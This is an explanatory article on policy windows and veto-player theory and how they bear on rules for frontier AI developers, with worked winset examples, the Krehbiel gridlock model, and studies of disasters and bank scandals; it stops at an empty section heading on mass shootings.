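# Political windows and veto players in the making of AI rules

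## What are policy windows and veto players, and which AI rules do they concern?

A policy window is a limited period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before an existing rule can change. Political scientists use policy windows to explain why governments suddenly act on matters they had left alone for years, and veto players to explain why proposals fail even when they are widely discussed. Together, the two ideas imply that a rule changes when a window opens and no veto player blocks the change. Both help explain the rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

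### Problems, proposals and politics

The window metaphor comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* asked how issues come to occupy the US federal government. Kingdon disagreed with the orderly account of government, in which officials notice a problem, civil servants draw up options and a political leader picks the best one. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), he treated these three steps as separate streams of activity that can occur in any order.

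The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. A condition can gain attention through statistics, complaints about an existing programme, or a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible and usually harmful event such as a plane crash. Which problems win attention depends on how people describe them as well as how severe they are, and different descriptions of the same facts can point to different policies. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which people have seen over five decades as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful product that adults may freely choose, and as part of an epidemic.

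Proposals develop much more slowly, in the policy stream. Researchers, legislative staff and interest-group analysts circulate papers, hold hearings and redraft bills, often for years. In passages collected in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon likens this to natural selection in a "primeval soup", where ideas collide and combine, and most fade. The ideas that survive look workable and affordable, they fit the specialists' values, and elected officials can imagine supporting them.

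Because this preparation takes so long, the proposal a government adopts after a crisis often predates it. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the newsletter writer gabsherm cites the 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The law drew on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the 2020 SolarWinds hack came to light. gabsherm adds that in this case and two others, the successful text came out of relationships inside government, which is discouraging for outside advocates who have a good draft but no contacts.

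The politics stream supplies the motive to act. It includes elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and what Kingdon called the national mood. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a usable proposal and receptive officials are present at the same time. A policy entrepreneur still has to join them. This is a person or group that works to attach a prepared proposal to a problem before the window closes.

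The multiple streams framework is one of the most widely used theories of policymaking. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply it. They also report the long-standing criticism that scholars use its terms but define them differently. An analyst who infers that a policy window was open because a law passed is reasoning in a circle, so evidence for a window has to come from something other than the result, such as a change of government or a measurable rise in attention before the vote.

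### When windows open and why they close

Some policy windows open on a schedule. Elections, budget deadlines and expiring laws force officials to reconsider matters they could otherwise leave alone, and advocates can prepare for these dates. Other windows open without warning, after accidents, scandals or sudden jumps in what a technology can do.

Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, derived four types of policy window from Kingdon's work. Routine windows follow the institutional calendar, and discretionary windows depend on the choices of individual politicians. Spillover windows open for an issue when a related issue already has a window. Random windows follow a crisis or accident.

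Howlett then looked for regularity in Canada, using counts of how often six issues, including acid rain, capital punishment and the nuclear industry, came up in the federal parliament between 1977 and 1992. Spectral analysis, which separates regular cycles from random noise, showed fairly strong cycles in all six series. Mentions of acid rain, for example, rose and fell in yearly and half-yearly cycles. This is weaker evidence than it might seem against the view that political attention is mostly luck, because a parliament that sits on a fixed calendar will give some rhythm to almost any subject. Mentions in debate also measure attention, not adopted laws.

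An unscheduled policy window opened for AI in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, the White House had favoured deregulation until then, but it briefly explored government review of the most capable systems before their release. The June order set up only a voluntary scheme.

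Policy windows are equally useful to people who want looser rules. Kingdon, whom Howlett quotes, observed that the scheduled renewal of a law creates opportunities to "change, expand or abolish certain programs". *Planning to fail*, a paper on climate policy, applies the three streams to the removal of measures that governments had thought necessary. The change of US administration in January 2025 can be read the same way. Opponents of AI regulation could point to a problem (the burden of differing state laws during a race with China), and they had a proposal to override those laws and a sympathetic president. Congress nevertheless dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that year.

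According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows close unused because attention moves to another problem. The activist resource site Commons Library, summarising Kingdon, lists more specific causes: the problem may appear to be fixed, people may conclude that nothing will happen, the crisis may pass, a key official may leave, or advocates may fail to agree on a single proposal. Officials may also feel that they have dealt with a matter once they have passed a law, even if it doesn't solve the problem, so a weak law can close the window for a stronger one.

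### Who can stop a proposal

Kingdon's framework explained how issues reach the government's agenda, but many of those issues never lead to an adopted policy. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé 2026) reviews later attempts to extend the framework to adoption. The most useful one here, by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, separates an agenda window from a decision window. In the agenda window, policy entrepreneurs attach a proposal to a problem. In the decision window, they try to get it adopted, and party numbers and veto powers matter at this stage. In a later revision, the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, and the content remains open to bargaining.

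The concept of veto players applies to the decision window. When two people own a house jointly, each is a veto player over its sale because neither can sell it without the other's signature. If one refuses, the status quo continues and the house stays unsold. In AI policy, the status quo is the rule, or absence of a rule, that remains if nobody agrees on a change. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, acted as a veto player in September 2024 when he refused to sign S.B. 1047, a bill that would have placed extensive duties on frontier developers.

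An informal blocker has no such legal power but can still stop a change through pressure, money or control of a party. New York's RAISE Act at first required outside evaluation of models, but CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition and was gone from the signed text. Legislators made that deletion, so the episode is evidence of influence but doesn't prove that any one company could have forced it.

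Then there is the agenda setter, the actor who decides which proposal the others consider, or whether they consider any. A friend who offers a group the choice of two restaurants has settled a good deal before anybody votes, since nobody can vote for a third. The chair of a legislative committee often holds this position. (The scholarly phrase "agenda setting" is broader, and covers everything that brings an issue to officials' attention.)

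Salience is the weight the public gives an issue compared with others. A leaking roof is a household's main concern during a storm but ranks below other chores in a dry month, even though the hole is the same size. Higher salience may make blocking a rule politically riskier, but it doesn't remove anyone's legal power to veto it.

### The rules at stake

Seven kinds of rule recur in the disputes over frontier AI. They differ a great deal in how much they demand.

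| Rule | What it requires of a company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Obtain official permission before training or releasing a model | OpenAI advocated it in 2023 |
| Compute threshold | Accept extra duties once the computation used in training passes a set amount | The EU AI Act |
| Published safety plan | Write, apply and publish a plan for finding and reducing severe risks | California's S.B. 53 |
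| Audit | Have independent outsiders test the model or check the company's compliance | Illinois's S.B. 315 |
| Incident reporting | Tell an authority about specified failures or harms within a set time | S.B. 53 and the EU's Code of Practice |
| Shutdown power | Keep the ability to switch a model off completely | S.B. 1047, which never became law |
| Preemption | Nothing directly: it settles whether state rules apply alongside federal ones | The moratorium that Congress dropped in 2025 |

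CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six US state bills, the EU's code and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include a safety plan, its publication in some form, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. Stricter measures have fared worse. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains a shutdown requirement. California added a mandatory outside evaluation to S.B. 53 but removed it before passage, while Illinois legislators kept theirs. This pattern fits the idea that a proposal passes once it no longer provokes anyone who can block it. Another reason for the similarity, according to CSIS, is that many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups helped draft the texts.

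Compute thresholds determine which developers a rule covers, though they look like technical details. S.B. 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) whose developers earn at least $500 million a year. The EU's strictest tier begins at 10²⁵. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the higher threshold and around fifteen between the two, so the lower threshold covered about six times as many models, before counting the revenue test. Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. In his veto message on S.B. 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones or more so. To address this problem, the EU lets its AI Office designate models below its threshold for the strictest tier.

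Deadlines for reporting incidents also vary. S.B. 53 typically allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU's code allows 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other specified harms.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal floor sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in place, while a federal ceiling overrides them. The same ceiling could loosen the rules in California and tighten them in a state that has none, so its effect depends on the federal standard, if any, that comes with it.

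### What US officials counted as the AI problem, 2016–2020

In an early application of the framework to AI, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) asked whether the emerging US federal agenda was "traditional", concerned with growth, security and expert advice, or "transformative", putting social aims and public participation first. The federal government had listed 66 documents from 2016 to 2020 as its key AI strategy papers. Schiff dropped a duplicate and two that barely discussed AI, then read the remaining 63, some 2,300 pages, and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and themes they mentioned.

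Ethics appeared in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the leading theme in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. The most common "problem" was the risk of failing to realise AI's benefits. Problems such as bias, inequality and human rights made up about 16% of the total. The solutions tended to be research funding, access to data, training for workers and cooperation between government and industry.

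The most striking finding for a theory of windows is that scandals, disasters and protests made up only about 4% of the focusing events that the documents mentioned, even though wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and crashes of self-driving cars had all received wide publicity. The share is low partly because Schiff also counted technical advances and victories at games, which a stricter definition limited to sudden and harmful events would exclude. Even so, only 10 documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest.

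Schiff suggests that ethical concerns stalled in the policy stream. Privacy and bias seemed to have technical fixes that an agency could adopt, but inequality had no obvious engineering solution, and proposals to reduce it went beyond what officials would accept. This explanation is plausible, but the documents cannot confirm it or rule it out, because they come mostly from executive agencies and contain little about Congress or lobbying, and because one person did all the labelling.

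The study covers a period before ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, came up too rarely in those five years for Schiff to include it in the analysis of problems. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, governments were meeting at an international summit on AI safety, and EU lawmakers were rewriting a draft law to cover the models behind ChatGPT.

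## How do veto players limit what can change?

Public attention can put AI on a government's agenda, but how far the rules then change depends on who has to agree. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the Greek-American political scientist George Tsebelis proposed asking whose agreement a change in the law requires. In Greece, it requires a majority in parliament. In the United States, it requires the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president's veto. His colleagues usually classified countries by whether they were presidential or parliamentary, had two parties or more, and had one legislative chamber or two.

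Tsebelis's book *Veto Players* (2002) calls bodies like the Senate institutional veto players, because a constitution gives them their power. It calls the parties in a coalition government partisan veto players. No constitution names these parties, but a coalition that needs every party's votes cannot legislate if one party refuses.

### The range that everyone accepts

The theory assumes that each veto player has an ideal point, which is the policy that player would choose alone. It also assumes that the player prefers whichever of two policies is closer to that point. A change is therefore possible only if some policy is closer to every player's ideal point than the status quo is. Political scientists call the set of such policies the winset of the status quo.

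In an invented example, duties on frontier developers run on a scale from 0 (no duties) to 100 (licensing). The status quo is at 10, and three veto players have ideal points at 20, 30 and 60. Real disputes rarely fit on one line, but the numbers make the reasoning easy to check.

The player at 20 is 10 points from the status quo, so it accepts any rule less than 10 points from 20, which means any rule between 10 and 30. In general, a player with ideal point *p* and a status quo *q* accepts everything between *q* and 2*p* − *q*. The player at 30 accepts rules up to 50. The player at 60 would accept even full licensing, because 2 × 60 − 10 is 110, which is beyond the end of the scale. All three agree only on rules between 10 and 30. A rule at 40 would fail because the player at 20 would reject it, even though the other two would accept it.

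The player closest to the status quo also sets the limit when the players want looser rules. If the law stood at 80, the same three people would all want to relax it. The player at 60 would be the closest and would accept nothing below 40, so any rule between 40 and 80 could pass. Whether these players tighten or loosen the law depends on where it starts.

Tsebelis doesn't treat ease of change as good or bad in itself, because obstacles to change help people who like the present rule and hurt those who dislike it. He gives the example of budget deficits, which countries with many veto players tend to keep at their existing level, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland.

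### More players, and players further apart

If a fourth veto player joins at 12, wanting only slightly more regulation than exists and accepting nothing above 14, the range of possible changes shrinks from 10–30 to 10–14. If a fifth then joins at 5, thinking the present rule already goes too far and accepting only rules between 0 and 10, the law stays at 10 even though four of the five players want stricter rules.

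Veto players also block more changes when their positions are further apart. If the current rule lies between the two most extreme players, any change moves it further from one of them, and that player vetoes the change. With the extremes at 20 and 60 on the scale, no rule in the 40-point range between them can change. With the extremes at 5 and 60, that range grows to 55 points.

A new player between the existing extremes makes no difference. If a player at 45 joined the original three, it would accept anything from 10 to 80, so the range would remain 10–30. The same is true from any starting point, because the player at 20 is the first to resist tightening and the player at 60 is the first to resist loosening. Tsebelis says that the others "absorb" such a player.

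Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, proves that absorption also holds when policies vary in several ways at once: a newcomer positioned in the area between the existing players must agree to every change they unanimously want. If the existing players all prefer some policy X to the status quo but a newcomer does not, then the line of points equally far from X and the status quo separates the newcomer from the existing players. The newcomer therefore cannot be in the area between them.

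A simple count of veto players can therefore mislead. A veto player may control only one legal route, and a government that can use another may not need that player's consent. In France, ordinances, which the government issues itself, need the president's signature, but this matters little when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. When the Socialist president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, over which he had no such veto.

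The European Union deliberately reduced its number of veto players. Until 1987, national ministers mostly decided by unanimity, which gave every government a veto. The Single European Act introduced voting by qualified majority, which requires more than half the votes but not all of them. Tsebelis notes that hundreds of proposals followed and that the EU completed its single market within five years. The new voting rule was probably only part of the reason, since the governments that gave up their vetoes to build a single market presumably wanted one.

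According to Tsebelis, many veto players with widely differing preferences are enough to keep a policy stable. But a policy can also be stable with few veto players, since a single ruling party that likes the present law will leave it alone.

### What the agenda setter gains

The winset shows which changes are possible, but which one the players adopt depends on who writes the proposal. In the earlier example, the players at 20, 30 and 60 can agree on anything between 10 and 30. If the player at 60 drafts the bill and the others can only accept or refuse it, the result will be just under 30. If the player at 20 drafts it under the same rule, the result will be 20, about 10 points lower.

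Once the player at 12 joins, the outcome can vary only between 12 and just under 14, whoever drafts the proposal. The right to propose gives no influence when no change is possible, so control of the agenda matters most when the veto players are already fairly close to agreement.

Tsebelis argues that the legislature sets the agenda in presidential systems and the government sets it in parliamentary ones, the opposite of what the names suggest. In a presidential system, the legislature writes the bills and the president can accept or reject them. In a parliamentary system, the government writes most bills and has procedural advantages in passing them. California's governor was in the same position as a president when S.B. 1047 reached his desk, although a governor can also influence a bill earlier by threatening a veto.

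An agenda setter who can keep a bill from coming to a vote is also a veto player. A committee chair who prefers a rule at 5 and can refuse to schedule a bill can block a rule at 20, even if everyone else would accept it.

### How an incident or a trade frees a blocked bill

Now suppose an AI incident leads the player at 20 to move to 40. That player's upper limit rises from 30 to 70. The player at 30 is now the closest to the status quo and accepts rules up to 50, so the range of possible changes widens from 10–30 to 10–50.

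If the player at 60 had moved to 90 after the same incident, the range would not have changed. So a large surge of alarm can have no effect on the law. It opens a decision window only if it reaches the most reluctant veto player, and the second most reluctant then sets the new limit. Opinion polls that report average concern are little help in judging where either player stands.

The status quo can also move while the text of the law stays the same. If AI models became more dangerous, officials might feel that a law they had placed at 10 now gave no more protection than a law at 0 once did. The player at 20 would then accept rules up to 40, even though nobody had become keener on regulation.

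A bill can also escape a veto if it covers a second issue. Suppose the original three players and the one at 5, who blocks any increase in duties, must also decide on preemption, on a scale from 0 (states legislate freely) to 100 (federal law displaces every state AI law). The status quo is 0. The original three want to stay there, while the player at 5 wants to move to 80. Tsebelis measures distance in a straight line, which for two issues is calculated with Pythagoras's theorem. The table gives each player's distance from four possible outcomes. A player accepts any outcome that is closer to their preferred position than the status quo is.

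| Player's ideal (duties, preemption) | Status quo (10, 0) | Duties only (20, 0) | Preemption only (10, 8) | Both (20, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| 30, 0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| 60, 0 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| 5, 80 | 80.2 | 81.4 | 72.2 | 73.5 |

The last player blocks a bill that only adds duties, and the other three block a bill that only adds preemption. All four prefer the combined bill to the status quo. The trade works because the players care about different things. It would fail if the player at 5 demanded much more preemption, since the player at 20 can give up only 10 points of distance.

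In this example, a single vote settles both halves of the bargain. Politicians also trade a vote today for a promise of support on another matter next year. Tsebelis leaves such promises out of his theory because, if he allowed them, almost any outcome would be acceptable to everyone and systematic analysis would be impossible. That is a reasonable choice for a theorist, but it means the theory doesn't cover a common way of passing laws.

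Linking a bill to another issue can also keep it blocked. *Revolving Gridlock*, a book about US lawmaking from Carter to Clinton, describes how Republican senators held up a minimum wage increase in September 1988 with a filibuster, prolonging debate so that the Senate could not vote. Their leader, Bob Dole, tied the bill to Senate action on President Reagan's nominees for federal judgeships, 25 of whom were still waiting. The Democrats dropped the bill within days.

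### Krehbiel's model of the US Congress

Under the constitution, the Senate is a single veto player, but it has 100 members and often needs more than a majority to act. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel worked out which of those members matter in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996) and then in his book *Pivotal Politics*. He starts by ordering the legislators from most liberal to most conservative.

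Ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, so 41 can keep one going. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators can sustain it. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare set out the order of moves. The median legislator, whose views are in the middle, proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. The filibuster pivot, the legislator whose vote decides whether debate ends, then lets the bill proceed or stops it. If it proceeds, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto.

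Suppose the president is a conservative. A bill that moves policy to the right has to satisfy the 41st senator, counting from the liberal end. If that senator objects, so will the 40 further left, and together they can sustain a filibuster. A bill that moves policy to the left has to satisfy the 67th senator, the veto-override pivot, who can join the 33 senators further right to sustain the president's veto.

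Under a conservative president, any policy between the 41st and 67th senators therefore stays where it is. This range is called the gridlock interval, and under a liberal president it runs from the 34th senator to the 60th. The median senator is inside the interval in both cases, so a majority can want a change and fail to get it. If the president is more moderate than the override pivot, the interval ends at the president's position rather than the pivot's.

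The House has no filibuster, so its interval runs only from its median to its override pivot. *Revolving Gridlock* combines the two chambers by taking the more restrictive limit on each side. This is a special case of Tsebelis's theory in which two legislators are the extreme veto players and everyone between them adds no further constraint.

In September 1988, for example, a majority of 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against raising the minimum wage, but they needed 60. By 1989 the wage was still $3.35 an hour, and *Revolving Gridlock* puts the override pivot's ideal at $4.00. The wage was 65 cents below that ideal, so this legislator would accept any new wage up to 65 cents above it, or $4.65. In March the Senate voted for $4.55, while President George Bush supported $4.25. The override pivot preferred both figures to the old wage, so the model cannot predict which side would win,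 and *Revolving Gridlock* leaves that to bargaining.

A policy that has been deadlocked for years can change when an election replaces the pivotal legislators, when voters change their minds, or when circumstances alter the policy's effects. Inflation, for example, eroded the minimum wage that Congress had set in 1977. For most of the 1980s, conservatives were content to see its value fall, but eventually it fell so far that even the override pivot wanted to raise it.

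An election can unblock some proposals while leaving others blocked. When Bill Clinton replaced Bush in 1993, the override pivot moved from the conservative side of the Senate to the liberal side, and Congress could take up bills that Bush's vetoes had stopped. But conservatives could still filibuster, and they did so to force compromises on some of Clinton's early proposals and block others.

Krehbiel's most disputed claim is that gridlock occurs whether or not one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Tsebelis reaches a similar view from the work of David Mayhew, who counted significant US laws and found about as many under divided government as under unified government. Tsebelis's explanation is that the filibuster usually forces the majority to win votes from the other party anyway. But the threat of a filibuster has not always been so important, and the filibuster pivot explains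 little about lawmaking before the 1970s.

Gridlock among legislators leaves room for others to make policy. Suppose the veto players are at 20, 30 and 60 on the earlier scale, and a regulator interprets an old law as imposing duties at 45. The player at 60 will block any move lower and the player at 20 will block any move higher, so no new law can reverse the regulator. Courts that interpret ordinary laws have the same freedom. Tsebelis cites research in which the European Court of Justice became less active after the member states stopped requiring unanimity and could overrule it more easily.

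### The labour-law test and a larger retest

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested his theory on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. The veto players were the parties in government, plus presidents and upper chambers that had a veto and different political majorities. The further apart the veto players were, the fewer significant laws a country passed. This remained true after he allowed for how long governments lasted and how much each differed from the one before.

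The book also reports that countries with more veto players passed more laws in total but fewer significant ones. This is what one would expect if each veto player would accept only a small move from the status quo.

In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) count only 75 significant laws in Tsebelis's sample, or about five per country over the whole period. They also note that when he divided the governments by type, the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning coalitions, in which every party is needed for a majority.

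Angelova and colleagues then ran a much larger test. They read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and over 200 by the OECD, and recorded about 5,600 reforms to social, labour, economic and tax policy in thirteen West European countries over about twenty years. They used election manifestos to place the governing parties on a left–right scale. Across all governments, the distance between the most extreme governing parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms.

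The retest found the effect in minimal winning coalitions, where the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to about 14 as the governing parties grew further apart. The theory applies most clearly to these coalitions because each party in them can stop a bill. The retest doesn't test quite the same prediction, though. The theory concerns how far a law can move, while the researchers counted each measure in a package separately. Their main analysis also left out presidents and upper chambers.

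The other results are closer to the idea of a policy window. Governments introduced about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank. The number of reforms also rose with a government's difference from its recent predecessors, from about 18 a year at the smallest difference to about 25 at the largest. Economic contraction and difference from predecessors measure the demand for change, and the distance between veto players measures the obstacle to it, so both explanations can hold.

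Other tests have given mixed results. Becher's *Constraining Ministerial Power* (2009) found that veto players in 20 OECD countries from 1973 to 2000 limited ministers' ability to change unemployment insurance and employment protection in line with their party's aims. Angelova and colleagues cite one study that found only a weak effect on Irish bills and another that found no effect on the ratification of international labour conventions.

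### Who counts as a veto player?

The results for different kinds of government point to the most practical objection, that analysts may count the wrong actors as veto players. Some coalitions include a party whose votes they don't need for a majority. Tsebelis counts such a party as a veto player anyway, because overruling a partner has political costs and might break up the government. Strøm, whose criticism Angelova and colleagues report, doubts this. A small party that leaves such a coalition loses its ministries and influence, while the government keeps its majority, so its threat to leave isn't very credible.

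Minority governments raise the opposite problem, since they need votes from outside the government. Tsebelis replies that they usually occupy the political centre, where they can look for support on either side, and that they can use parliamentary procedure to get bills passed. But the critics seem to be right on this point, because Curini and Zucchini's model fitted the evidence considerably better when they counted the opposition parties that support a minority government as veto players.

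Formal power is also an inconsistent measure of real power. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) argue in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, using evidence from 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015, that institutions with equal veto powers on paper differ in how much they constrain legislation. Tsebelis treats a court as a veto player when it can strike down laws as unconstitutional, but not when it only interprets ordinary laws that the legislature could rewrite.

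The theory does not count informal blockers as veto players. A company that opposes an audit requirement has no vote, so within the theory its lobbying matters only if it changes a veto player's ideal point or persuades an agenda setter to hold the bill back. The theory's calculations still work, but they don't explain how lobbying produces these effects, which is the most interesting part. As with policy windows, analysts risk circular reasoning unless they name the veto players and their positions before the vote.

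### Where preferences come from, and blocking for votes

The theory takes veto players' preferred policies, or ideal points, as given. Tsebelis compares institutions to shells and says that the results depend on the people who occupy them. To predict a particular law, an analyst needs to know what those people want and where the status quo is, and both are hard to measure. The status quo is hard to locate because, for example, a single law on workers' health may change rules on accidents, compensation and maternity leave that different governments passed at different times. Tsebelis therefore predicts only that, on average, veto players whose preferences are far apart should produce fewer significant changes, whatever the status quo.

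A legislator's position can also reflect several pressures. John Chafee, a Republican senator from Rhode Island, faced a close election in 1988 when the Senate voted on whether to end a filibuster against a minimum-wage increase. His state's voters generally favoured the increase, his party leaders opposed it, and he risked losing either business support or labour goodwill. He voted to end the filibuster. An analyst could use that vote to place Chafee on the liberal side of his party, but the placement would then not explain why he voted that way.

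On AI regulation, people may not have a single place on the scale. Someone might want strict incident reporting but no licensing. Legislators may also be unsure what a bill would do. *Revolving Gridlock* argues that such uncertainty usually makes them cautious but can lead to large changes when the public already considers the present situation very bad.

A deeper objection is that some politicians block proposals they would otherwise accept. Broockman and Butler, in *Partisan Obstruction in Antimajoritarian Institutions*, give the example of a task force on the US budget deficit. Senators John McCain and Mitch McConnell had recommended creating it, but helped to block it in 2010 after President Obama endorsed the idea. Journalists reported that Republican leaders did not want Obama to get the credit. In the worked example, this would be a player at 30 who votes against a move from 10 to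 30 because of who proposed it.

Broockman and Butler tested the idea with survey experiments on sitting elected officials. The officials recognised that their party could gain by denying its opponents a popular success. When they had to judge less prominent proposals quickly, they opposed them more often if told that the other party supported them. Answering a survey has no political consequences for a politician, so the experiments are better evidence that the motive exists than of how often it decides real votes.

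One reply is that these politicians still care about policy, but over a longer period. Broockman and Butler themselves assume that a party gives up a reform it likes now to weaken its opponents and win more later. On this view, politicians still have ideal points, but the simple calculation fails because it covers only one bill at a time.

The objection matters for policy windows because, on this account, the incentive to obstruct grows with the public's desire for action. A serious AI incident could make a reluctant legislator more willing to regulate, but it could also make denying the other party a success more valuable. Politicians can also respond to a popular proposal from the other side by backing a version of it. In 1988 Bush's presidential campaign expected Congress to raise the minimum wage whatever he did, so he came out in favour of an increase, hoping to share the credit and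 influence the amount.

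## How often do crises and scandals lead to new rules?

An AI incident could push a reluctant legislator to support regulation or to obstruct it, and we can't tell from theory which happens more often. Studies of other crises suggest that they usually draw attention to a problem and often lead legislators to introduce more bills. Most of those bills fail, and the laws that do pass can loosen the rules as well as tighten them. There is no reliable overall rate, such as one law for every ten crises, because researchers define both crises and rules in different ways.

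### Why famous cases mislead

Histories of regulation tend to start with a well-known law and work back to the disaster that came before it. That method can't show how often disasters lead to laws, because it leaves out the disasters that didn't lead to any.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries, whether or not they had reformed. Each government had graded its own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 measures to reduce the risk from natural disasters, such as early-warning systems. They compared the change in each country's average grade between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of its disasters in 2007–2011, relative to its own history. Countries that had suffered more or worse disasters than usual improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less.

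Chile and Japan both had disasters far deadlier than their long-run averages. Chile's grade rose by 0.85, one of the two largest increases in the sample, while Japan's hardly changed. Someone who studied only Chile would conclude that disasters bring reform.

People can easily credit an event with a change that was already under way. Of the 85 countries, 63 reported better policy in the later period, and all of them were taking part in a United Nations programme that asked for these improvements. Anyone who picked a disaster at random would therefore probably find better policy a few years later, even if the disaster had contributed nothing.

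The study has its own weaknesses. Governments have reason to grade themselves generously, and some reforms take longer than four years. An average across 85 countries can also hide a few where a disaster did affect reform.

Near misses are harder to count than disasters. Two planes that narrowly avoid a collision may alarm a regulator as much as a crash would, but a disaster database leaves the incident out because nobody died. If officials then tighten the rules, researchers using the database will see a reform with no event before it and underestimate how much events matter. Researchers who count only the laws that passed similarly miss bills that failed by a few votes.

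### Which disasters get attention

In *After Disaster*, the American political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to understand why some disasters change what officials discuss and others don't. His lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare list five influences on the attention a disaster receives: media coverage, the deaths and damage it causes, how widely its effects spread, how many people and groups speak up about it, and whether they support or criticise existing policy.

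These influences explained attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes. Birkland's explanation is that there is more politics around earthquakes, as testimony before Congress illustrates. When witnesses spoke about a particular earthquake or hurricane, they talked mainly about disaster relief. When they had no particular event in mind, hurricane witnesses still talked mostly about relief, but earthquake witnesses discussed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal program to limit the damage from future earthquakes.

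An organised group that already wants better prevention can use the next disaster to argue for it. Where no such group exists, legislators may pay for repairs and move on. The comparison of the two hazards fits Kingdon's view that a policy window is of little use without a policy entrepreneur who has a proposal ready. But it can't prove that organisation explains the different outcomes, since hurricanes also differ in coming every year and with some warning.

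Opponents of new rules organise too. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that groups often try to expand or contain an issue afterwards. After an oil spill, for example, environmental groups might blame the whole industry, while the company might blame one captain. If the company's account prevails, the spill can be front-page news for weeks without anyone proposing a new rule for other ships.

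### What scandals do to public opinion

People may follow a scandal closely without wanting the law to change. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested whether news of bank scandals makes people want stricter regulation. In early 2020 they surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, and about 17,500 of them returned for the main experiment.

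Each participant read one randomly chosen article. Some read about a real scandal at a large bank in their country, such as Wells Fargo's treatment of its customers in the United States. The control group read ordinary business news about a company that wasn't a bank. All participants then said how much they agreed with six statements, including one that executives who take excessive risks should face jail.

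The researchers wrote five versions of the scandal article. One described only the misconduct, one followed a victim, one blamed cosy relations between banks and government, and two added comments from either a left-wing or a right-wing party. Every version raised support for regulation, by 0.10 to 0.13 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That is enough to move a person in the middle of public opinion past about six in every hundred others. A flattering article about a bank did not significantly lower support. Anger accounted for part of the scandal effect, according to the project's report on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results.

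The effect is small, but participants read only a little coverage. In a real scandal, people see many stories over weeks, which could add up to a larger shift, though other news and the bank's own defence would compete with those stories. Participants answered straight after reading, so the results don't show how long the change lasts.

In the main experiment, the effect was not statistically significant in Switzerland or the United Kingdom. When Culpepper and colleagues repeated the test later in 2020 with scandals at different banks, the average effect was about half as large, at 0.06. They found it in Australia, France and the United Kingdom but not in Germany, Switzerland or the United States. They suggest that the Swiss trust their banks more, which their survey supports, and that the American election campaign interfered with the effect. They had not predicted any of these national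 differences, so the explanations are tentative.

Bank regulation is also a favourable subject for this kind of experiment, because many people know little about it and the main parties have not divided over it. The article with comments from the right worked at least as well as the one with comments from the left. In *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, Culpepper and Lee found no significant link in a 2018 survey between the party Australians supported and their views on regulating finance.

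A scandal may also make it harder for politicians to block a law. According to a Prospect review of Culpepper and Lee's 2026 book *Billionaire Backlash*, scandals can turn latent opinion into outrage, and legislators who usually side with corporate lobbyists then find it too embarrassing to block legislation, at least for a time.

### From bills to laws: mass shootings

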